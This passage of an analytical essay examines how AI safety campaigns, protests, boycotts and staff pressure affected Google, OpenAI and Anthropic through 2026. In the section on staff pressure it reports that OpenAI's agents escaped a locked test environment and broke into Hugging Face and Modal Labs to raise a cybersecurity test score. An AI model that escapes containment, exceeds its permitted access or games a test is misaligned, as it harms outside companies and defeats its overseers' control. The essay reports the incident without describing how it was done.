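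The improvement was also incomplete. In early 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, and published impressive test results but no safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said it did not think the upgrade triggered its framework's requirements, but that it had done extra safety tests and would share them shortly. This resembles its claim in 2025 that an "experimental" release needed no report. In both cases, Google decided for itself which releases its safety commitments covered, which PauseAI's first demand was meant to prevent. Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode complained that companies that disclose nothing get "a free pass" while those that disclose risks face scrutiny, a version of the penalty on disclosure that Johnston had warned about.

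PauseAI also gained from the campaign in ways that did not depend on Google. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several MPs who signed the letter later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that the group helped organise in December 2025, and that the letter helped establish the group's voice in British AI policy. Miller had already told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation. If Google had promptly met all three demands, Miller's case for a law would have been weaker, so PauseAI stood to gain whether or not Google complied.

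### The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a commercial subsidiary under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it announced plans to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Critics accused it of abandoning its founding promise to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity and not for anyone's private gain. Unlike the Seoul commitments, this promise had legal force, because state attorneys general can sue to keep a charity's assets devoted to its purpose. OpenAI was headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of both states.

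On 9 April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". They asked Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to stop OpenAI's restructuring and keep the non-profit in control.

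On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. The concession did not make the company any more agreeable towards its critics. Ten days later, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it valued the "critical work of civic leaders and organizations" but that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

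OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, under conditions it had agreed with the two attorneys general. The conditions preserved the OpenAI Foundation's powers over the choice of directors and the release of models. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed. These conditions are far more specific than anything in the Seoul commitments, and officials can enforce them.

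The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI still turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits that it had adopted when it first took their money. The overlap between the two boards also weakens the non-profit's control, although the December 2024 plan would have ended it.

In the terms of the bargaining model, nearly all of the threatened harm came from the two attorneys general rather than the campaign itself. OpenAI could have ignored an open letter, but it could not safely ignore officials who might sue to block the restructuring. A lawsuit would have been especially costly that year, because part of a very large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing the restructuring by the end of December.

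Jennings and Bonta had also started looking into the plan before the campaigners wrote to them. Jennings told a court in December 2024 that she was reviewing it, and Bonta's office asked OpenAI for information that same month. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, was suing to stop the restructuring, and in February 2025 he led a bid to buy the non-profit's assets. The two inquiries, the lawsuit and the bid would each have made the original plan harder to carry out even without the campaigners' letter.

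The campaign could still have changed what the officials did. Former employees know things about a company that officials don't, and law professors can show the officials which arguments would hold up in court. The attorneys general in both states are also elected politicians, and may find it easier to confront a famous company when local charities and unions are asking them to.

Suppose the officials had a 60% chance of insisting on non-profit control without a campaign and an 80% chance with one, and that a campaign would never have dissuaded them. Given that they did insist, the chance that the campaign made the difference is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. If the chance without a campaign were only 20%, the result would be 75%. These numbers are invented, but because the result depends so much on what the officials would have done anyway, the outcome alone can't establish whether the campaign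 mattered. Researchers would need to find out how likely the officials were to insist before the letters arrived, perhaps from their offices' internal records.

OpenAI's statement is some evidence that the campaign had an influence, since it mentioned civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. But a company has good reason to say it listened to the community if the alternative is saying that officials left it little choice.

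The dispute continued until the restructuring was complete. The Midas Project published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how the organisation had changed, and organised an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about its plans. More than 10,000 people signed it, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers soon contacted the group's founder, who was its only employee.

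### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On the evening of 19 August 2025, Tyler Johnston's roommate messaged him that a man was at their door with legal documents. Earlier that month, a sheriff's deputy had knocked at the door of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife (Zvi, *OpenAI #15*). Calvin received two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*).

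Besides Encode and The Midas Project, recipients of the subpoenas included the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the campaign group Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Verge reported that many recipients were asked about any involvement with Musk or funding from him. They were also asked for the name of everyone who had ever funded them, and for all their documents and communications about OpenAI's restructuring.

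Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was trying to find out whether rivals were backing its critics, and that Encode had sided with Musk in court. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, according to The Decoder.

Calvin, however, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of SB 53, a bill that Encode was lobbying for at the time. He had spoken to the press about the subpoena earlier, but he gave his full account only in October, after the bill had become law. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

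The two explanations imply different subpoena recipients and different requests. A company looking for Musk's influence would mostly subpoena groups connected to him. Two recipients fit this explanation well. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, though Calvin said the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk's role in the group did not exist. The Future of Life Institute had received a large donation from Musk a decade earlier.

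The Midas Project seems unlikely to be a front group for Musk. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, the group said it had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and that it had described him as running xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Its public record supports this, since it had drawn the press's attention to xAI's missed deadline three months before the subpoena.

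The scope of the requests also counts against Kwon's explanation. OpenAI needed to ask only about a group's funding to find out whether Musk was paying for it. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quotes Johnston as saying that the company could have asked him directly, and he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, OpenAI wanted to know whom the groups had talked to about the restructuring, which the attorneys general were still reviewing. A list of those contacts would have been useful to a company trying to get its plan approved. However, lawyers in big lawsuits routinely ask for more than they need and expect to negotiate, so the broad requests are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to intimidate the groups.

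The subpoenas harmed the groups that received them, whatever OpenAI's motive. The Verge described requests broad enough to overwhelm some of the groups with paperwork and legal fees. A group with one employee may have to stop its other work to answer a lawyer's letter that costs OpenAI almost nothing to send. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage of the dispute. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation.

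Some of OpenAI's own staff objected to the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who led its work on keeping to the company's mission, criticised them on X and said that he might be risking his career by doing so. OpenAI's lawyers may not have foreseen this reaction. Researchers who joined because of the company's mission have friends in the groups it subpoenaed, and a developer that treats its critics roughly may lose goodwill among employees it can't easily replace.

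The episode is the most direct evidence that campaigning against an AI developer can lead it to retaliate. It is weaker evidence that campaigning destroys cooperation, because none of these groups is known to have been cooperating with OpenAI. Showing that would require a case in which a company stopped sharing models or plans with a moderate group because of what campaigners had done. The subpoenas do suggest that the risk of retaliation extends beyond radicals. Petitions and reports were enough to draw subpoenas, since none of the seven groups had blocked a doorway, and at least one, the San Francisco Foundation, is a conventional charitable foundation.

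These groups were all involved in a dispute that threatened OpenAI's finances. Google faced a protest and an accusation from 60 politicians, but the demand was easy to meet and nobody with legal power was about to act on it. xAI faced little more than bad press. OpenAI was negotiating over its legal structure, with billions of dollars depending on the result, and was in court against a rival founder. Of the three companies, the one under the strongest pressure retaliated, and its critics also won the most. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they give campaigners reason to doubt that lawful and moderate methods will keep relations friendly.

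The subpoenas did not silence either group. Calvin was publicly criticising Google's reporting within months, and The Midas Project later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Unlike when the group complained about xAI, California can now penalise a developer for failing to follow its own published framework. The Midas Project therefore no longer has to rely on embarrassment alone, though it does have to persuade the state to act. The subpoenas may have deterred smaller groups that were considering similar campaigns, but there would be no record of this.

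## Protests, hunger strikes and boycotts at AI companies

The campaigns over safety reports and OpenAI's restructuring mostly held companies to promises they had already made. People who protest outside AI companies usually want much more, often a halt to development, and they have no votes, contracts or legal powers to back up the demand. Between September 2025 and December 2026, their protests grew from hunger strikes by three men to marches of several hundred people.

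### From three hunger strikers to marches of hundreds

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing immediately. Days later Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). They asked only that DeepMind halt development if the other companies did too. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Trazzi ended his within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat.

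Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in late February 2026. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop AI. In March, Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

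About 400 people joined the group's march on 11 July. Later that month its members stood outside Anthropic with a large black flag and planned to return every day until the company met their demands (Los Angeles Times, *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026).

### Occupations, rallies and arrests

On 10 August more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry after two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the occupation with QuitGPT, which runs the boycott of ChatGPT. The occupation was one of a series of actions in more than 20 states urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech", so legislators were as much the target as OpenAI.

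Dozens of people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall on 17 September. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a non-profit founded by climate activists and by civil rights and trade union leaders, organised rallies in 50 American cities for a freeze on AI development until Congress sets rules. Only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

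By November many protesters had shifted their focus to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors. Stop AI demonstrated outside Anthropic on 17 November, two days before the company's shares began trading (KALW, *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week*, 2026). A larger rally on 19 November called for a ban on RSI. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, relaying The Guardian, reported about three dozen people by 11 a.m., while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported more than 100 in total. Both figures could be right if people kept arriving.

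Stop AI held its sit-in at the entrance later that day. Police arrested four people at the request of the building's owner and gave them citations, according to KTVU. The group had tried the same tactic at OpenAI in February 2025, when police arrested three people for trespassing (KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*). In New York, about 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange on the day of the listing. They were more worried about pension savings and the power of billionaires, and organisers said police arrested several of them, according to Common Dreams' *Stop the Tech Oligarchs*.

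| Date | Target | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 3 hunger strikers | Stop development; at DeepMind, only if others do |
| February 2026 | Several offices in London | About 300 | Slow down |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Up to about 200 | Conditional pause pledge |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | About 400 | Conditional pause pledge |
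| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI's Washington office | More than 30 | Politicians should reject the technology companies |
| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | Dozens | Pause, treaty, local emergency, staff resignations |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI | About 24 | Freeze until Congress sets rules |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | More than 100 | Ban on RSI |
| From 23 November 2026 | Anthropic | 1 hunger striker, joined by others | Stop RSI, or warn users |

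Turnout in San Francisco fell after July, although the news about AI became more alarming. The drop may reflect timing rather than weaker support, because the marches in March and July were on Saturdays and the later rallies were on working days. Even the largest of these crowds was too small to disrupt a company's business for long, so any influence had to come through journalists, politicians or the company's own staff.

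### What a conditional pause pledge asks for

Stop the AI Race wants AI companies to pledge to pause if every other major developer credibly does so. The pledge covers developing models as well as releasing them, so a company that held back a finished model but kept training the next one would break the pledge.

The condition attracts people who would avoid a more radical protest. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march because he admired the demand's "elegance", and he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). But Transformer argues that such a hedged demand limits how many people will join. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data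 centres. Campaigners therefore face a trade-off, because a protest over many grievances may draw a larger crowd but gives executives no definite demand to accept or reject.

Press coverage can also leave out the condition attached to a demand. Futurism described the March protest as a call for "a complete stop to AI development", far more than Stop the AI Race had asked for. An executive who knew of the protest only from such coverage would think the marchers had left no room for negotiation.

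Some critics thought the demand for a pause was aimed at the wrong people. During the 2025 hunger strikes, one argued online that the developers would almost certainly never all agree to pause unless the American government made them, so protesters should ask the companies to lobby for a mandatory pause. The protesters' demands later moved in this direction. At the November rally, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said the company should lobby governments and work with its rivals to secure a complete ban on recursive self-improvement.

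### A fast with eight ways to end it

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and reached the tenth day on 2 December (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026). He had already spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI. He listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them was met (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026).

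Anthropic could meet two of the conditions by itself. One is to halt all its AI research, development and training and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, which no company would do for one protester. The other is to put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Two more conditions depend on governments ratifying a treaty or using executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement. The rest include a collapse of civil infrastructure, a decline in his health past limits he had set, and finding a better use for his time.

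The warning is a more realistic request than it sounds. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so it would not have to admit anything new. Callender also planned to make the same demand of OpenAI, which would reduce the chance that only Anthropic lost customers over it. But if the company gave in to a hunger strike, it would have reason to expect more. Callender also sensibly limited the risk to his health, which weakens the threat because Anthropic could expect him to stop before he came to serious harm.

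Anthropic did not immediately reply to a journalist's question about the strike, Davis reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). This is weak evidence about the company's attitude to dialogue, since companies often ignore journalists while talking to the people concerned.

### How company leaders answered

Demis Hassabis came closest to answering the marchers' main demand in January 2026, when he said "I think so" about a collective pause. Google did not change anything or promise to, so the remark was not a concession. Campaigners may still find it useful, because they can quote it if he later calls a joint pause unthinkable. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, but this does not contradict the remark, since even a signed conditional pledge to pause would have allowed the releases while rivals were still developing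 their own models.

As of July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly answered the marchers' demands, according to Financial Express (2026). On 30 November, the eighth day of Callender's fast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports these details and quotes Amodei's announcement.

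The delay is a concession in that Anthropic moved in the direction protesters had asked for, but it is not the pledge they wanted. The marchers had asked for a promise that would take effect only once Anthropic's rivals joined in. Anthropic instead accepted a short delay by itself and kept the right to decide when it would end. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

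There is little reason to think the hunger strike caused the delay. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so Anthropic had probably decided to postpone it before Callender began fasting on the 23rd. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the new model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. In September he had argued for slowing the industry down, and earlier in November Anthropic had told regulators that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI. Protests over the previous year may have made a delay easier to justify inside the company, but so may the staff letter and the models' alarming behaviour.

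Amodei and the protesters still disagreed about how much to restrict recursive self-improvement, a difference they could at least discuss. He called a model that builds its successor with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised", but he proposed a speed limit instead of a ban. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on future ones, with an exception for safety research, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

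Moving towards the protesters also drew criticism from the opposite side. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said the plan would let established companies write the rules and keep competitors out. After Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its RSI threshold, prominent supporters of faster development accused it of being disingenuous about safety. In terms of the bargaining model, conceding to one group can raise the risk of a campaign by another, so the company gains less from each concession.

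### The QuitGPT boycott

A boycott lets people who can't get to San Francisco put pressure on OpenAI. QuitGPT asks people to cancel their subscriptions, but its campaign also included the Washington occupation, where placards such as "OpenAI bought my Senator" criticised the company's political influence. OpenAI could not answer that complaint by publishing a better safety policy.

The number of people who sign up to a boycott is a poor measure of what it costs the company. Suppose a million people pledge to quit ChatGPT, a tenth of them pay $20 a month for it, and half of those cancel. The company loses 50,000 subscribers and $12 million a year. If 20,000 of them would have left anyway, the boycott costs it $7.2 million a year. An independent estimate would require subscription or payment data to compare cancellations with their usual rate. App deletions are a poorer measure, because many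 people who delete an app never paid for it, and bad news about a company can make people leave without any boycott.

If boycotts work mainly through a company's reputation, as King found, QuitGPT could influence OpenAI without costing it much money. But to credit the boycott with a particular policy change, one would need to know that QuitGPT had asked for that change and that OpenAI had not already planned it. The Washington occupation makes it harder to credit the boycott, because the occupation's organisers asked politicians to act and OpenAI would have its own reasons to respond to politicians.

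### Press coverage and recruitment

Press coverage is the best-documented effect of the protests. Morgan notes that Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism covered the 2025 hunger strikes, though only three people took part. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a Pull the Plug member got 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the Washington Post after standing on a chair and interrupting a London conference in September 2026. A small group can get coverage on this scale with few resources, but the coverage doesn't show that anyone at a developer changed their mind.

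Recruitment also grew, though mostly after bad news. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681, about fourteen times the rate before the break-in, in the week in September when Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The timing suggests that Coxon's warning prompted most of these sign-ups, though some may have come from the protests PauseAI held in Paris, London and Berlin that week. The figures are PauseAI's own and count people who signed up, some of whom may never have taken part in any activities.

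These numbers fit the view that protest groups are better at recruiting people who are already alarmed than at alarming others. Without PauseAI, many of the 681 might have found no group to join. Pull the Plug had about 300 members nine months after its launch, and its organisers say an anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds it.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Security staff told employees to take off their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with the company's logo, although they had found no sign of an attack under way. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, according to Transformer. The lockdown is the clearest documented effect on a developer's security. It may also have slightly reduced dialogue, since employees told to hide where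 they work are unlikely to stop and talk to a protester at the door.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect, and there is no good reason to count them as opponents of AI.

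The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack and said he was never a member. Anyone could post on the server, so the messages are consistent with that statement, but they give opponents an easy way to connect him with a law-abiding organisation.

The firebombing is weak evidence about protest in general. Hundreds of people marched in March and July, and the arrests at OpenAI and Anthropic were for sit-ins and occupations. The suspect had written online about extinction from AI, but executives discuss that danger too, so he could have come across the idea without any protest. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people a peaceful outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism did not produce the violence one might have expected. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many attacks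 there would have been without the organising.

Moderate groups have also punished violent language. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' offices. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Parting with him protected the center's reputation, and perhaps its relations with the companies, but the center lost someone it had hired to reach the public.

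No public evidence suggests that OpenAI stopped meeting any moderate group because of the threat or the firebombing. Anthropic's leaders kept calling for a slowdown later in 2026, but neither incident targeted them, so their openness is weak evidence of how OpenAI's executives reacted. Threats are more likely to reduce informal contact than to end formal meetings, and outsiders would rarely hear about a conversation that an employee decided not to have.

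### Staff as the audience

Many protesters hope to reach the companies' employees. During the 2025 hunger strike, one supporter argued that Anthropic was a good target because many of its employees care about safety. In the supporter's view, a man on hunger strike at the entrance would start more arguments there than at a company whose staff cared less, and it would look worse if security removed him.

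David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit that warns about the risks of AI, doubted that the November rally would have much influence on Anthropic's staff, some of whom he thought had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Coxon gave a different account when he resigned, writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, protesters who warn of extinction mostly tell Anthropic's staff what they already know, and might teach OpenAI's staff more. Anthropic's staff would need a realistic way out of the race, which a conditional pledge is supposed to offer.

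Both men are campaigners, so neither is neutral, but Coxon worked at both companies. He also resigned before the 17 September march where Stop the AI Race urged employees to quit, so that appeal can't have caused his resignation. Two months later he spoke at the rally outside Anthropic, alongside the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Protests have given former employees a platform, whether or not they persuaded anyone to leave.

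Some organisers have tried a friendlier approach. In October 2026 Dony Christie held a picnic in a San Francisco park that he chose because it lies between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), he asked why people at the two companies couldn't "just meet at a park in between them and work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups. Callender, who wants a complete stop, disagreed politely with a researcher who thinks better security would solve much of the problem. The guests could not make commitments for any company, but the picnic shows that someone who protests outside a developer's office for a month may still be willing to talk.

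Urging employees to resign is harder to reconcile with dialogue, because those most likely to leave over safety are also those most likely to argue for it in meetings, answer an outside group's email or tell a manager that the protesters have a point. Resignations can still help a campaign, since an employee who leaves can speak freely, as Coxon did, and the company loses scarce skills.

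## Staff pressure and the company pledges of 2026

While protesters outside AI companies were trying to win over employees, many employees were already pressing their executives. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Staff pressure is one of several possible reasons for these decisions, and the order of events helps to distinguish between them.

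### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

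A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask their employers to stop. OpenAI endorsed the letter, but its statement, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A letter that executives are happy to sign puts little pressure on them, though staff can quote it later.

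OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. A New York Times article, republished by the Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees, described what followed. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Staff at several companies urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. That same week, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

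On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who would have "employee-like access", check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but proposed no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

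### Why companies listen to their staff

AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, so they care what those researchers think. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire its practices. But the mechanism is plausible, because losing a senior researcher can delay a project for months, while a march does a developer very little harm.

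Staff also know things that campaigners can't find out. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised them much more. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" A campaigner would have had to wait for the company to publish the terms.

Employees are also more believable than most campaigners, because they understand the technology and usually earn more if the company does well. An investor may therefore take a warning more seriously from an employee than from a protester. Roy Bahat, who runs an investment firm, told the New York Times that "sober researchers" who had prided themselves on being even-handed were now "sounding terrified".

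The same position makes staff vulnerable. They have signed confidentiality agreements, they may hold shares that will be worth a lot after a listing, and the company can fire them. One response is to organise. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Earlier in 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies not to loosen restrictions on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

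### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

A 2024 dispute shows what staff can win when their demand is narrow. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that company documents with his signature gave OpenAI the power to carry out such a threat. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements.

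The cause is much easier to identify here than in 2026. OpenAI changed exactly the terms that former staff had complained about, within days of the complaint becoming public, and no accident or pending share sale explains the change better. But it took a journalist's involvement as well as a refusal, and OpenAI gave up little, since it said it had never used the clause and keeping it would have put off recruits. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether staff could get a company to delay a profitable model.

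The reversal may have made later staff pressure easier, because people could leave and speak without losing their savings. Kokotajlo went on to run an AI safety advocacy organisation and said he had counselled Coxon before Coxon resigned.

### Four explanations for the pledges

Staff pressure, outside campaigns, the security incidents and the companies' own interests could each have led to the pauses and the evaluator pledges. We would expect the companies to act at different times and make different promises depending on which of these was the cause.

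| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pressure | Soon after the staff letter or Coxon's resignation | What staff had asked for |
| Outside campaigns | Soon after marches or boycotts | A conditional pause pledge, or a halt |
| Security incidents | Soon after the July attack, starting at OpenAI | Better containment, monitoring and testing |
| Regulation and share offerings | Before elections and listings | Promises that reassure investors and lawmakers at little cost |

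The security incidents explain the training pauses best. OpenAI stopped training soon after it discovered what its agents had done, and Altman said the breach had forced it to. Amodei also gives the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down; the other is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, and he urged all developers to act as if the incident had happened to them.

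The attack could also explain the promise of embedded evaluators. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from more access, but its argument is sound.

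However, the idea can't have come from the attack, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed in June that frontier developers be required to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The attack may instead have persuaded Anthropic to do on its own what it had wanted the law to require of all frontier developers, and to give the evaluators more access.

Coxon's resignation probably affected when the companies spoke, and how quickly OpenAI matched Anthropic, more than what they said. The timing in September is consistent with staff pressure, since Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon resigned, while employees were asking executives for a pause. Amodei also took the essay's central phrase from the staff letter and linked to it. But he had signed that letter himself, and he is unlikely to have worked out a 3,800-word plan for the whole industry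 in four days. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Staff also asked for a pause but got inspectors, a much smaller concession from the companies. Altman's remark offering to slow down alongside rivals came closest to what they wanted. He made the offer to employees before Amodei's essay appeared, and that audience and timing are the best evidence that staff pressure moved him.

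There is less direct evidence that the outside campaigns influenced the companies. Protesters had marched for a conditional pause pledge in July, and none of the companies made one. Amodei mentions the 2023 call for a pause only to say that it made little sense at the time, and he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman's offer resembles the marchers' demand. So does Anthropic's position in June that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so, according to Quartz (2026). The companies may have taken this idea from campaigners, or they may just have noticed that no one wants to stop alone.

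Campaigners may also have influenced the companies through their staff. Kokotajlo's conversations with Coxon are one example, though neither side deserves all the credit for Coxon's resignation.

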